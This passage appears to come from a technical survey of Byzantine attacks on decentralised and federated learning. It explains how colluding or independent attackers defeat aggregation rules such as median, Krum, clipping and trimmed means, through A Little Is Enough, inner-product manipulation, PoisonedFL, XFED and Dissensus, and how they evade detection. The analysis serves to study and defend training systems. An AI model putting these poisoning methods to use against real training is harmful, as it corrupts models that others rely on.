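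Under the Metropolis rule, replacing several attackers with one can reduce the attacker weight at each honest node, even when no honest node has more than one attacking neighbour. Suppose the ring of twenty honest nodes has two attackers, each linked to a different ten. Each attacker has degree 10, so its honest neighbours give it a weight of 1/11, whereas a single attacker linked to all twenty gets 1/21. Under uniform weighting, the attacker weight is 1/4 in both cases.

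When weights are based on data size, several participants can be treated as one without special care. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) studies hospitals that train a model through a server, which can weight each hospital by its share of all the training records. If two hospitals pooled their records and took part as one, their weight would be the sum of their separate weights, and the other hospitals' weights would not change.

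A calculation that merges several attackers into one must therefore keep the original weights rather than recalculate them for the smaller network. By the same arithmetic, an attacker gains from posing as several nodes, which a later section covers.

### Attackers that never change their messages

The steady-state formula from the previous section, x = (I − Q)⁻¹ R c, also covers several attackers if c lists their constants and R has one column for each attacker. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ R then gives each attacker's share in each honest node's final value. The shares are nonnegative and sum to one at each node, so every honest node ends at a weighted average of the attackers' constants.

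Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, interpret the shares as probabilities. They study people who average their friends' opinions, and their "stubborn" people correspond to the attackers. In this interpretation, a random walk starts at honest node i and continues until it reaches an attacker. At each step, it moves to node j with probability equal to the weight that the current node gives to j. Attacker k's share in node i's final value is the probability that the walk ends at k, known as a *hitting probability*.

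To see why, write p_ik for this probability. The first step either reaches attacker k directly or leads to an honest node, from which the walk continues, so

p_ik = w_ik + Σ_(honest j) w_ij p_jk.

In matrix form this is P = R + QP, with solution P = (I − Q)⁻¹ R, the same matrix as before. An honest node's weight on itself makes the walker pause there but does not affect where it goes when it leaves.

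#### Identical constants

If all the attackers send the same constant, it doesn't matter where the walk ends, and every honest node converges to that constant. Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013), in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, describe merging nodes in terms of electrical circuits, treating each link as a wire and each final value as a voltage. Nodes at the same voltage can be "glued" into one without changing any voltage, because no current flows between them. Parallel wires to the glued node then combine into one whose conductance is the sum of theirs. In averaging, this corresponds to merging attackers that send identical messages and adding up their weights. Gluing keeps all the existing wires, which corresponds to holding the weights fixed. The analogy requires nodes to work out their weights from link strengths that are the same from both ends,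 a condition that uniform weighting satisfies.

In a connected network, one attacker that holds a constant value and has a link to a single honest node is enough to make all the honest nodes converge to that value, as Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) prove in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*. Additional attackers with the same constant can only change how quickly the honest nodes converge to it.

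#### Different constants

The honest nodes generally fail to agree when the attackers use different constants, as Yang and colleagues also note. This is because the hitting probabilities depend on each node's position in the network.

Vassio and colleagues point out that an attacker has a share in a node's final value only if some path connects them without passing through another attacker. One attacker can therefore shield part of the network from another. If every path from attacker 1 to a group of honest nodes runs through attacker 2, the constant that attacker 1 sends has no effect on that group.

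#### Two attackers on a line

The chain A–B–C from the previous section had one attacker, linked to A. Now link a second attacker to C. Each honest node has two neighbours, so all the weights are 1/3:

new A = (first attacker + A + B) / 3
new B = (A + B + C) / 3
new C = (B + C + second attacker) / 3

The honest nodes start at 0.

| After round | Both send 10: A and C | B | They send 10 and −10: A | B | C |
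|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 | −4.4 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Final value | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If both attackers send 10, all three nodes still end at 10, but they get there faster than with one attacker. The largest eigenvalue of Q falls from 0.92 to (1 + √2)/3, or about 0.80. Each round multiplies the remaining errors by about 0.80, so they halve roughly every three rounds instead of every eight. Ghaderi and Srikant observe more generally that adding stubborn agents speeds up convergence, even if their values differ.

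If the attackers send 10 and −10, nodes A, B and C settle at 5, 0 and −5. A walker who starts at A reaches the first attacker before the second with probability 3/4, so A ends at 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × (−10) = 5. From B the two are equally likely, and from C the probabilities are reversed. The errors fall by two-thirds each round because the values at A and C are always opposite and B never moves. From other starting values, the errors would eventually shrink more slowly, to 0.80 of their previous size each round.

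One broadcast attacker linked to both A and C could not produce this outcome, even by changing its message every round. A and C start at the same value, have the same weights and would always receive the same messages, so their values would stay equal. A point-to-point attacker could produce it by sending 10 to A and −10 to C. The weights would remain 1/3 even if the nodes recomputed them, since A and C would each still have two neighbours.

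In the opposed case, the average of the three honest nodes stays at 0, so someone who monitored only the average would not detect the attack.

Training on honest data corrects such a split less than it corrects a common shift. With the loss and step size from the previous section's training example, each honest node multiplies its value by 0.9 before averaging. If both attackers send 10, the nodes settle at about 7.5, 6.5 and 7.5 instead of 10. If they send 10 and −10, A and C settle at about 4.8 and −4.8, hardly closer together than without training.

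### Other aggregation rules

Under a rule other than the plain average, several attackers act as one if a single attacker with their combined weight could produce the same result while the honest inputs and their weights stay the same.

#### Clipping with a fixed radius

In the clipping rule of He and colleagues, node i computes

new x_i = Σ_j w_ij (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ)).

The function clip shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ. If τ is fixed in advance, a group of attackers always merges at one node. After clipping, each of their differences has length at most τ, so the average of these differences does too. A merged attacker that sends x_i plus this average is therefore not clipped and has the same effect as the group.

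A single attacker that replaces several must average their clipped differences rather than their original messages. Suppose the node holds 0, the clipping threshold τ is 1, and two attackers, each with a weight of 0.1, send 5 and −0.5. Clipping reduces the 5 to 1, so together they move the node by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. One attacker with a weight of 0.2 has the same effect if it sends 0.25. If it sent the average of the original messages, 2.25, clipping would reduce that to 1 and the node would move by 0.2.

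Clipping makes it harder to merge attackers across a network into one broadcast attacker, because the clipped differences depend on the receiving node's model. Suppose two honest nodes hold 0 and 3, and two attackers with equal weights at both nodes send 10 and −10. With τ = 1, the clipped differences cancel at both nodes. A merged attacker would have to send 0 to the first node and 3 to the second to have the same effect, but a broadcast attacker sends every node the same message. Equal weight ratios are therefore no longer enough for merging. Attackers that send identical messages can still be merged, since each node clips those messages in the same way.

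Fixed-radius clipping thus limits the attackers' pull on one node to δ_i τ, however many there are, but this does not make it a strong defence. Gaucher and colleagues note that no fixed threshold can meet their definition of robustness, which requires, among other things, that attackers have no effect on a node whose honest neighbours all hold the same model as it does. With a fixed radius, attackers can still move that node by δ_i τ.

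#### Weighted medians

A *weighted median* is a value with at most half the weight below it and at most half above it. For models with many parameters, the rule takes the median of each parameter separately. The result depends only on the total weight at each value, so attackers that send identical messages have the same effect as one attacker with their combined weight.

An example in *Fall of Empires* (2019) has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers that send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, while the honest average is +0.1, so the attackers have reversed the direction of the training step. One attacker that sends −3 with a weight of 2/5 has the same effect on a weighted median. If the rule counted that attacker as a single ordinary input, the median of the four values would be 0. Merging the attackers into one therefore requires converting the unweighted median to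 a weighted median first.

When the attackers send different messages, replacing them with one merged attacker that sends their average can change the result. If the two attackers send −4 and 2, which fall on opposite sides of the honest values, the median is 0.1. A merged attacker that sent their average, −1, would change the median to −0.1. The merged attacker can reproduce the original result by sending 0.1. Moving all the attackers' weight to 0.1 only reduces the weight above and below it, so 0.1 is still a median. Apart from ties, this works for any messages at one node.

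The same trick works for the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the inputs. Each input pulls on this point with a force equal to its weight, regardless of distance. The attackers' pull balances the honest inputs' combined pull there, so the honest pull cannot exceed the attackers' total weight. Attackers with that total weight can therefore produce the same result by all sending that point.

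Malkani's experiments show that one heavily weighted attacker can do much more damage under rules based on weight than under robust rules based on the number of participants. In Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of skin images from six medical centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training data. Under a median weighted by data share, its update is always the result, and the other five centres could not change it even if they all colluded. Malkani also repeated the training without this centre, to separate the effect of its attack from the effect of losing its honest data. Beyond the loss from the missing data, the attack reduced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under the weight-dependent rules and by 2.3 to 3.8 points under the robust rules based on the number of centres.

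#### Adaptive clipping

Gaucher and colleagues avoid the problem of a fixed radius by having each node set its threshold from the inputs. The node uses the largest threshold for which the inputs at least that far away have a total weight of 2b or more, where b is the assumed limit on the attackers' weight. Identical messages act as one message with their combined weight, because the threshold depends only on the weight at each distance. Different messages can affect the threshold as well as the average.

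Suppose a node holds 0 and has honest neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two attackers send 10 and −10. All six neighbours have a weight of 0.1, and b is 0.2, so the inputs at or beyond the threshold must have a weight of at least 0.4. The four farthest inputs are the two attackers, 4 and 3, which makes the threshold 3. The attackers' clipped messages cancel, and the honest ones move the node to

0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) = 0.9.

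If a single attacker with a weight of 0.2 replaces them and sends their average, 0, the four farthest inputs are the honest ones, so the threshold falls to 1 and the node moves only to 0.4. The original attackers cancelled each other in the average, but their distance also kept the honest models from being clipped.

In this example, the merged attacker could still produce 0.9 by sending 1.6. It would need to know the honest inputs to calculate that value, because the attackers' own messages do not determine it.

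#### Trimming by number

Attackers that send identical values can still fail to act as one if nodes trim up to a set number of values. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes a common version of this trimming called W-MSR. A node removes the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It removes the smallest values below its own in the same way, then takes a weighted average of the rest. If F = 1 and two attackers send the same very high value, the node removes one and keeps the other, whereas it would remove a single merged attacker.

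The merged attacker also satisfies the assumption that at most one neighbour is malicious, which the group violates. A guarantee for F = 1 therefore does not extend to two attackers, however small their combined weight. A limit on attacker weight doesn't have this problem. Gaucher and colleagues note that if each link has weight ω, a bound of b on the attacker weight amounts to a limit of b/ω attacking neighbours.

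Weighting the final average does not change how values are selected for trimming. In the weighted trimmed mean that Malkani tested, the server still removes a fixed number of values from each end, regardless of how much data each hospital has.

#### Krum

Some rules choose one of the inputs instead of averaging them. Blanchard and colleagues first consider a server that picks the input with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. They show that this rule tolerates one attacker but not two that collude. One attacker sends a very distant value to drag the overall average away from the honest inputs, and the other sends that average. That input always has the smallest sum, so the server picks it.

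For example, let the honest inputs be −1, 0 and 1, and let the attackers send 100 and 25. The average of all five is 25, so the server picks 25 as the input closest to the average. The attackers could move the result arbitrarily far by choosing a larger first value and setting the second to the new average. If both sent the same distant value, the server would pick the honest input 1, because the average would be closer to the three honest inputs than to the attackers' value. The attack requires different messages, so neither a merged attacker nor a group restricted to identical messages can reproduce it.

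Blanchard and colleagues designed *Krum* to prevent this attack. With n inputs and at most f attackers, Krum scores each input by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the input with the lowest score. Distant inputs no longer affect the result, but inputs in tight clusters score low, and attackers can reduce the distances between their inputs to zero by sending identical messages.

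Suppose five honest inputs are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and two attackers both send 3. With n = 7 and f = 2, each Krum score uses the three nearest neighbours. Each attacker has the other at distance 0 and two honest inputs at distance 1, so its score is 2. The best honest score is 6, so Krum picks 3. If a single attacker sends 3 instead, then n = 6 and f = 1, and each score still uses three neighbours. The attacker's score rises to 11, and Krum picks the honest input 2, which has a score of 9. Giving the single attacker double weight would not change this result, since Krum ignores weights.

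*Fall of Empires* proves that attackers who all send the same vector can make the model step in the wrong direction. Each attacker sends the average honest gradient multiplied by a small negative number. If the honest gradients are far enough apart and there are enough participants, Krum selects that vector.

#### Conditions by rule

The table assumes that the merged attacker keeps the group's summed weight and that all other weights stay the same.

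| Rule | Attackers send identical messages | Attackers send different messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | Merge into one broadcast attacker | Always merge at one node, into the average message; across a network, merge into a point-to-point attacker, or into a broadcast attacker if the weight ratios match |
| Clipping with a fixed radius | Merge into one broadcast attacker | Always merge at one node, into the average of the clipped messages; across a network, generally need a point-to-point attacker |
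| Weighted median, geometric median | Merge into one broadcast attacker | The average message can fail; at one node, sending the result itself works, apart from ties |
| Adaptive clipping based on weight | Merge into one broadcast attacker | The average message can fail because it changes the threshold |
| Trimming by number | Can fail because the number of inputs changes | Can fail for the same reason |
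| Krum | Can fail because the cluster disappears | Can fail because the distances and the number of inputs change |

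## How much does coordination add to an attack?

A group of attackers has the same combined weight in an honest node's average whether or not its members cooperate. Cooperation affects how well they use that weight. The word "coordination" can mean three different things here:

- *Shared knowledge*: the attackers pool what they see, such as their own data or the models that honest nodes send them.
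- *A shared message*: they all send the same model or gradient in a given round.
- *A shared direction over time*: they keep pushing the honest models the same way from one round to the next.

An attack may involve only coordination or only knowledge of the honest models. For example, a group can agree on a new random message each round without knowing anything about those models.

### Adding up the pushes

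Suppose 25 attackers have equal weights, and each pushes a node's average by one unit. If they all push in the same direction, the pushes sum to 25. If they pick directions independently at random, the pushes mostly cancel, like the independent errors in the previous section, and typically sum to about 5, the square root of 25. In a model with many parameters, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the sum is close to 25 and its length is close to 5.

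The same arithmetic applies across rounds. The table gives the typical total for 25 attackers over 100 rounds, assuming nothing undoes the earlier pushes.

| | New random direction every round | Same direction every round |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker picks its own direction | 50 | 500 |
| All attackers share one direction | 250 | 2,500 |

In this example, keeping the same direction every round multiplies the total shift by 10, and sharing a direction among the attackers multiplies it by 5. Only sharing requires them to coordinate. In real training, honest gradients gradually undo earlier pushes, so keeping the same direction helps less. If training removes a tenth of the accumulated shift each round, a steady push levels off at 10 times its own size, and a push in a new random direction each round levels off at about 2.3 times.

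These calculations are for a plain average. Under a robust rule, the attackers must also keep the rule from discarding their messages, and knowing what the honest models look like helps them do this.

### Hiding among the honest models

Many robust rules discard or limit inputs that lie far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can do serious damage while staying close to the honest average. Honest models differ because each node trains on different samples. The attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of each parameter, then all send the same vector, which is slightly off the average in every parameter, so some honest values lie farther out than theirs. With 24 attackers among 50 nodes, the attackers' value is the median if two honest values lie beyond it and the other 24 lie on the opposite side.

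If all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate the average and spread of the honest models without seeing them, by pooling models they have trained honestly themselves. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, corrupting 20% of the nodes reduced accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Krum picks a single input, so only one attacker has to send the vector. This vector can be closer to the honest models than they are to one another, because two honest models differ by the random errors of both, whereas the attackers' vector has a small deliberate shift in place of a random error. The attack still needs coordination, since a few attackers must share their data to estimate the average.

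Inner-product manipulation, the attack from *Fall of Empires*, reverses the training step, as in the previous section's examples for the median and Krum. It works because the guarantees for these rules limit how far the result can be from the average honest gradient, but not its direction. As training approaches a good model, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences between honest gradients remain. Eventually the permitted error is larger than the gradient, and the result can point backwards. For the median with 13 honest nodes and 12 attackers, *Fall of Empires* proves that this can happen once each component of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values. The attackers need to know at least the direction of the average honest gradient, and the threat model lets them see everything.

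A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation have the same structure, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) points out. In both, every attacker sends an estimate of the true gradient plus the same extra vector. That vector comes from the standard deviations in A Little Is Enough and is the reversed gradient in inner-product manipulation.

### Tailoring the message to the rule

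*Sensitivity-curve maximisation* also uses knowledge of the aggregation rule. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir introduced it in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) and extended it in a 2024 paper. A sensitivity curve plots the shift that P identical messages z cause (the measure from the previous section) against z. For a plain average the curve rises without limit, but for a rule that rejects outliers it rises to a peak and then drops to zero. The attackers all send the value of z at the peak.

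In this example, a rule averages every input within 3 of the median, and the honest inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Two attackers that both send 4 raise the median to 1, which puts 4 just within range, and the result is 8/7, or about 1.14. If they both send 5, the rule discards both values and the result is 0. A lone attacker can raise the median only to 0.5, so the highest value it can send without being discarded is 3.5, which gives a result of about 0.58.

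The attackers need the rule, its settings and the honest inputs to find the peak exactly. Schroth and colleagues assume that the attackers have all this, but suggest that the attackers' own models might be enough for an estimate. Every attack assumes P identical inputs, so the attackers always send the same message. The experiments therefore compare coordinated attacks with each other and do not measure what coordination adds.

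#### Experiments

The 2023 simulations used 32 nodes, with a 70% chance of a link between any two. The nodes fitted a linear model with ten parameters, and every honest node had an honest majority in its neighbourhood. The attackers either sent a large constant or used an attack tailored to one of three rules: the trimmed mean, Talwar and Tukey. Talwar and Tukey give no weight to inputs beyond a cut-off, and Tukey also reduces the weight of inputs as they approach the cut-off. Each rule usually did worst under the attack tailored to it, but the attack on Tukey harmed Talwar slightly more.

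In 2024, Schroth and colleagues used 30 nodes with the same chance of a link and added a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Without attackers, accuracy was about 96% to 98%, depending on the rule. They compared the tailored attack with the A Little Is Enough attack and with an attack that sends large values.

| Rule | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, which reduces the weight of distant inputs | Digits | The tailored attack did most damage and could reduce accuracy to random guessing, about 10% |
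| IOS, which repeatedly discards the input farthest from the average | Digits | The tailored attack did most damage |
| Clipping with an adaptive threshold | Linear model | Large values did most damage |

Clipping was the only rule for which no optimal attack was found. The message that moves a node farthest changes direction from one round to the next, so the attackers have to balance immediate damage against pushing in a consistent direction.

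The trimmed mean's results depend heavily on how much it trims. In both papers it removed 6.88% of the inputs from each end, which is only one or two values in a typical neighbourhood of 21 to 23 nodes. According to the 2024 paper, once the attackers exceed the trimmed share, the trimmed mean becomes as easy to move as a plain average. Its failure against larger groups of attackers is therefore weak evidence about how trimming would perform with a suitable limit.

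### Keeping a direction over time

The 2024 version of the attack also aligns each round's push with the previous one. Two pushes of length 1 move the model by 2 if they point the same way, by about 1.4 if at right angles, and by nothing if opposed. Schroth and colleagues tested this separately by having attackers send large values to nodes that used the median. Choosing a new random direction each round did the least damage. Always opposing the honest update slowed learning considerably when there were few attackers and stopped it when there were more. This is direct evidence that persistence matters, but only for one rule and one simple task.

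Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how consistent two earlier attacks were by counting how often the attacker switched between pushing a parameter up and pushing it down from one round to the next. The server used a trimmed mean, and there was one fake client for every five genuine ones. In the MPAF attack, more than 35% of the parameters reversed direction in every round. In the Fang attack, about 10% did so during most of the first 1,000 rounds and more than 40% in roughly the last 1,500.

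Flipping direction weakens an attack because opposite pushes cancel. If each push independently had a 10% chance of reversing the direction of the one before, 1,000 equal pushes on one parameter would typically add up to about 95 pushes in a single direction. With a 40% chance, they would add up to about 39.

The Fang attack did serious damage while flipping was rare, and the model recovered when flipping became common. Rare flipping may have made the attack more damaging, but the damage may also have kept flipping rare. The attack opposes the honest direction of training, which changes less from round to round while the model is still far from a good one.

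Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids flipping by picking one random direction at the start and having every fake client push in that direction in every round. The attackers need no information about the genuine clients beyond the global models that the server sends to everyone. Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, on five datasets, against plain averaging and eight defences. Error rates rose by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the final model was close to random guessing or worse.

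#### Defences with a memory

A rule that treats each round separately cannot stop a small, persistent push. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that, for any method that does not use information about who sent which message in earlier rounds, there is a training problem on which an error at least proportional to δσ²/μ remains however long training lasts. Here δ is the attackers' share of the nodes, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

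One remedy is *momentum*, in which each node sends a running average of its gradients. A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to notice in one round, but averaging over 100 rounds divides the honest nodes' random variation by 10 and leaves a constant shift unchanged, so the shift becomes five standard deviations. Repeating the same shift every round makes an attack stronger, but it also lets a defence that tracks past rounds identify the attackers.

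Attackers can defeat a defence based on running averages by taking turns. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an example with three nodes, each malicious at a different time. All three running averages end up biased, and no rule can recover the right direction from them.

### Attackers that don't communicate

Attackers who send identical messages normally need some way to agree on them. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that such coordination is unrealistic on a large scale, because an attacker with 20% of a million clients would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact without anyone noticing. In its scenario, malware infects many phones and then works independently on each one, so the attackers share a goal but exchange no information.

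They call an attack *non-collusive* if no attacker shares information, "explicitly or implicitly", with the others or with an outside controller while it prepares its message. Formally, let K_i be everything attacker i knows when it creates its message, and P_i what it knew before the round, including its code, its own data and the global models it has received. The attack is non-collusive if, for any two attackers i and j, K_i without P_i and K_j without P_j have nothing in common.

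In XFED, each attacker computes the update it would have sent if it were honest and shifts it in the opposite direction. The attacker uses how much the global model has been changing to judge how large a shift will pass as normal.

Mouri and colleagues tested this on six datasets covering handwritten characters, clothing, photographs, shopping records and movement sensors. Attackers made up 20% of the clients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on MNIST, averaged over the last tenth of training. The XFED figures are for the generally stronger of its two variants. The last column covers all six rival attacks, which also include Min-Max and Min-Sum. In both, the attackers share a message that is no farther from the honest updates than those updates can be from one another.

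| Defence | XFED | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL | Strongest of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 81.4 | 5.0 | 83.6 | 85.2 (Fang) |
| Median | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 14.3 (Fang) |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 21.3 (Fang) |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 11.9 (Fang) |
| Clipped-Clustering | 80.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 23.6 (Min-Max) |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 25.2 (Min-Max) |
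| FreqFed | 80.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 35.2 (Min-Max) |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 34.1 (Min-Max) |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 (Min-Sum) |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.3 (Min-Max) |

Mouri and colleagues count eight of the nine defences in the table as beaten, all except FLTrust. With FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and compares each incoming update with it. FLTrust held XFED's damage below nine percentage points on every dataset.

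XFED's lead is largest against defences that filter or cluster whole updates. On MNIST, the Fang attack did more damage than XFED against the median and the trimmed mean, but it had the advantage of using the aggregation rule and the compromised clients' honest updates. The attacks also differ in the direction and size of their messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coordination. PoisonedFL did far worse here than in Xie and colleagues' tests. Mouri and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to settings and say that it generalises poorly to training in which every client takes part in every round.

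XFED's attackers don't need to communicate because training gives them a common direction. When clients have similar data, their honest updates consist of a large common part and smaller individual differences. If 25 attackers reverse their updates, the common parts add up to 25 times the size of one, while the individual differences add up to only about 5 times the size of one. In most experiments, all clients drew their data from the same distribution, which favours the attack. On the shopping data, the attack did less damage as the clients' data became less similar, though accuracy without an attack also fell.

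### Is a preset direction coordination?

XFED's formal definition counts the attackers' code as prior knowledge. It would therefore allow a random direction written into the malware, even if every infected phone pushed in that direction. Apart from its preset direction and settings, PoisonedFL uses only the global models, so clients that received all of those models could run it without exchanging anything. The word "implicitly" in the verbal definition might rule this out, but the formula does not.

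A preset direction is best regarded as coordination before the attack. The attackers all push the same way, and often send the same message, without knowing what the others see during training. In the arithmetic above, 25 equal pushes in the same direction sum to 25 no matter when the attackers agreed on it.

The difference does matter for detection. Monitoring network traffic for contact between attackers would not reveal a preset plan, but comparing their messages might. FoolsGold compares clients' updates and reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another. On MNIST, the five other attacks tested against it each removed less than five points, but XFED, whose attackers send different messages based on their own data, removed 36. Sending identical messages can therefore be a handicap. However, FoolsGold is an erratic defence, and XFED removed about ten points or less in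 five of the eight main tests.

### Identifying the attackers

Collusion also makes attackers harder to identify. As the previous section described, Pasqualetti and colleagues found that identifying k colluding attackers requires a network that stays connected after the removal of any 2k nodes, while identifying k independently faulty nodes requires one that stays connected after the removal of any k. These networks are called (2k + 1)-connected and (k + 1)-connected, because they have at least that many separate paths between any two nodes. With k = 3, the network must be 7-connected if the attackers collude and 4-connected if the faults are independent, and each node needs at least that many neighbours.

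The smallest case shows why colluding attackers need the extra paths. Four nodes form a ring: an observer O has links to P and Q, and both of these have links to a distant node F. All weights are 1/3, at most one node is malicious, and O, P and Q start at 0. After one round, P reports 0 and Q reports 3. There are two explanations:

- F started at 0, so P is honest and Q is lying.
- F started at 9, so Q is honest, since (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3, and P is lying.

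The liar can keep this up indefinitely by calculating what it would have sent if F had started at the other value, so O cannot tell which explanation is true. A third separate path from F would let O tell, because its messages would support one explanation and the other would then require two liars.

Suppose 2k nodes separate the observer from part of the network. Half of them report values that fit one set of starting values on the far side, and the other half fit a different set. Either half could be the k attackers. To keep up the deception, the attackers must know the weights and the values around them and all simulate the same false history.

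Independent faulty nodes would produce a consistent false history only by coincidence, so the observer can normally rule that out. Identifying the faulty nodes still requires k + 1 separate paths. If only k nodes separated them from the observer, those k could have invented everything the observer received, and it could not tell which group was faulty.

Collusion makes less difference if the honest nodes only need to detect that some node is misbehaving. A (k + 1)-connected network is generally enough to detect k colluding attackers, but not to identify them.

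Pasqualetti and colleagues call misbehaviour "malicious" if honest nodes cannot identify it, and "faulty" otherwise. The k + 1 result therefore shows that any k nodes can misbehave in ways that the others can identify, but not that attackers who never communicate will misbehave in those ways.

The results also depend on strong assumptions. Attackers must broadcast, and every honest node must know the whole network and an upper limit on k. In the exact method, each node tests every possible set of k + 1 suspects, which is 23,751 sets for k = 3 in a network of 30 nodes. The theory covers only gossip, where the values an honest node averages fully determine its next value. In training, each honest node also adds a gradient that the others cannot predict because it comes from private data, and the method would treat any such addition as misbehaviour.

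## How much do the attackers' positions in the network matter?

Position matters most when honest nodes have few links to the rest of the network and when training is short. A single well-placed attacker can stop the honest nodes from finding their average, even if its weight is tiny. In simulations of plain averaging, attackers in carefully chosen positions reduced accuracy by about 30% more than attackers in random ones. In some networks they were three times as successful at planting a backdoor.

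### The two-clique argument

He and colleagues show how little an attacker needs. Take two *cliques*, A and B, groups in which every node has a link to every other. One link joins A to B, and one attacker has a link to each clique. All the nodes in A hold 0, and the honest nodes want to compute their average. Consider two possible worlds:

- The nodes in B also hold 0. The attacker poses as the gateway to a third clique whose nodes all hold 1. The honest average is 0.
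- The nodes in B hold 1. The attacker poses as the gateway to a clique whose nodes all hold 0. The honest average is 0.5.

In both worlds, A has one link that seems to lead to a clique of 0s and another that seems to lead to a clique of 1s. A receives the same messages in both, so any algorithm gives the same answer, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds, however many rounds the algorithm runs. The nodes could still agree on a value, such as the majority value 0, but in the second world this would ignore half of the honest nodes.

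The attacker's weight can be very small. Suppose each clique has 100 nodes and the same node in A holds both outside links. With uniform weights, that node gives the attacker a weight of 1/102, and the other nodes in A give it none. But the real clique B also gets only 1/102. The attacker's weight therefore matters relative to that of the honest links across the network's weakest division. Gaucher and colleagues turn this comparison into a general limit, which a later section covers.

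A weak connection between two parts of a network causes problems even without attackers. He and colleagues trained two cliques joined by a single link to recognise handwritten digits, with digits 0 to 4 in one clique and 5 to 9 in the other. Under the geometric median, the trimmed mean and a third robust rule, accuracy stuck at about 50% because nodes treated the one model from the other clique as an outlier. They recommend adding random links. One extra link sped up learning with plain averaging and with their clipping rule, but the three earlier rules got past 50% only when nodes also averaged the rule's inputs in random groups before applying it.

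An attacker that takes over an existing node also removes an honest one. If two cliques of ten nodes are joined by a single link, compromising the node at either end of it splits the remaining honest nodes into two disconnected groups, while compromising any of the other 18 leaves them connected. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the same network can therefore meet the conditions of a guarantee when the attackers are well spread out, but not when someone chooses their positions to do harm.

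### Pushing neighbours apart

Most of the attacks in earlier sections drag all the honest models in one direction. He and colleagues' *Dissensus* attack instead tries to stop them from agreeing. In ordinary averaging, node i's honest neighbours pull it towards them by

Σ_(honest k) w_ik (x_k − x_i).

The attackers calculate this pull and reverse it. Each attacking neighbour sends

x_i − ε × (honest pull) / δ_i,

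where ε sets the strength of the attack. Dividing by the attacker weight δ_i makes the attackers' combined contribution exactly −ε times the honest pull.

Suppose a node holds 2 and has three neighbours, two honest ones holding 5 and 8 and one attacker, with all four weights equal to 1/4. The honest pull is 3/4 + 6/4 = 2.25. With ε = 1, the attacker sends −7 and the node stays at 2, which is the "sandtrap" attack described earlier. With ε = 2, the attacker sends −16 and the node moves to −0.25, away from its honest neighbours. The attackers must know the models around each victim and generally have to send each victim a different message.

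Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested the Dissensus attack on 20 nodes, four of them malicious, with ten neighbours each. They measured the error rate of the worst-off honest node on handwritten digits. Dissensus raised it from 10% to 91% under plain averaging, from 11% to 86% under the trimmed mean and from 14% to 87% under the median, but the rate reached only 15% under Krum. A Little Is Enough, an attack designed for training with a server, did not push the error rate above 18% under any of the nine aggregation rules.

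### Pushing along the weakest division

Gaucher and colleagues show that Dissensus approximately maximises the differences between neighbouring honest models after one more round of gossip. They call the attack short-sighted because some differences disappear quickly in later rounds.

How quickly depends on the *Laplacian matrix* of the honest network, which has each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of differences between nodes. If its eigenvalue is μ, a round of gossip with step size η multiplies the pattern by 1 − ημ. Take four honest nodes in a line, with edge weights of 1 and η set to one over the largest eigenvalue:

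| Pattern of differences | Eigenvalue | Left after one round | Left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the line against the other | 0.59 | 83% | 39% |
| The two ends against the middle | 2 | 41% | 1% |
| Each node against its neighbours | 3.41 | 0% | 0% |

The longest-lasting pattern of disagreement corresponds to the second-smallest eigenvalue, μ2, the network's *algebraic connectivity*. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and corresponds to the pattern in which all nodes agree. The eigenvector for μ2, the *Fiedler vector*, usually divides the network where it is most weakly connected, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other.

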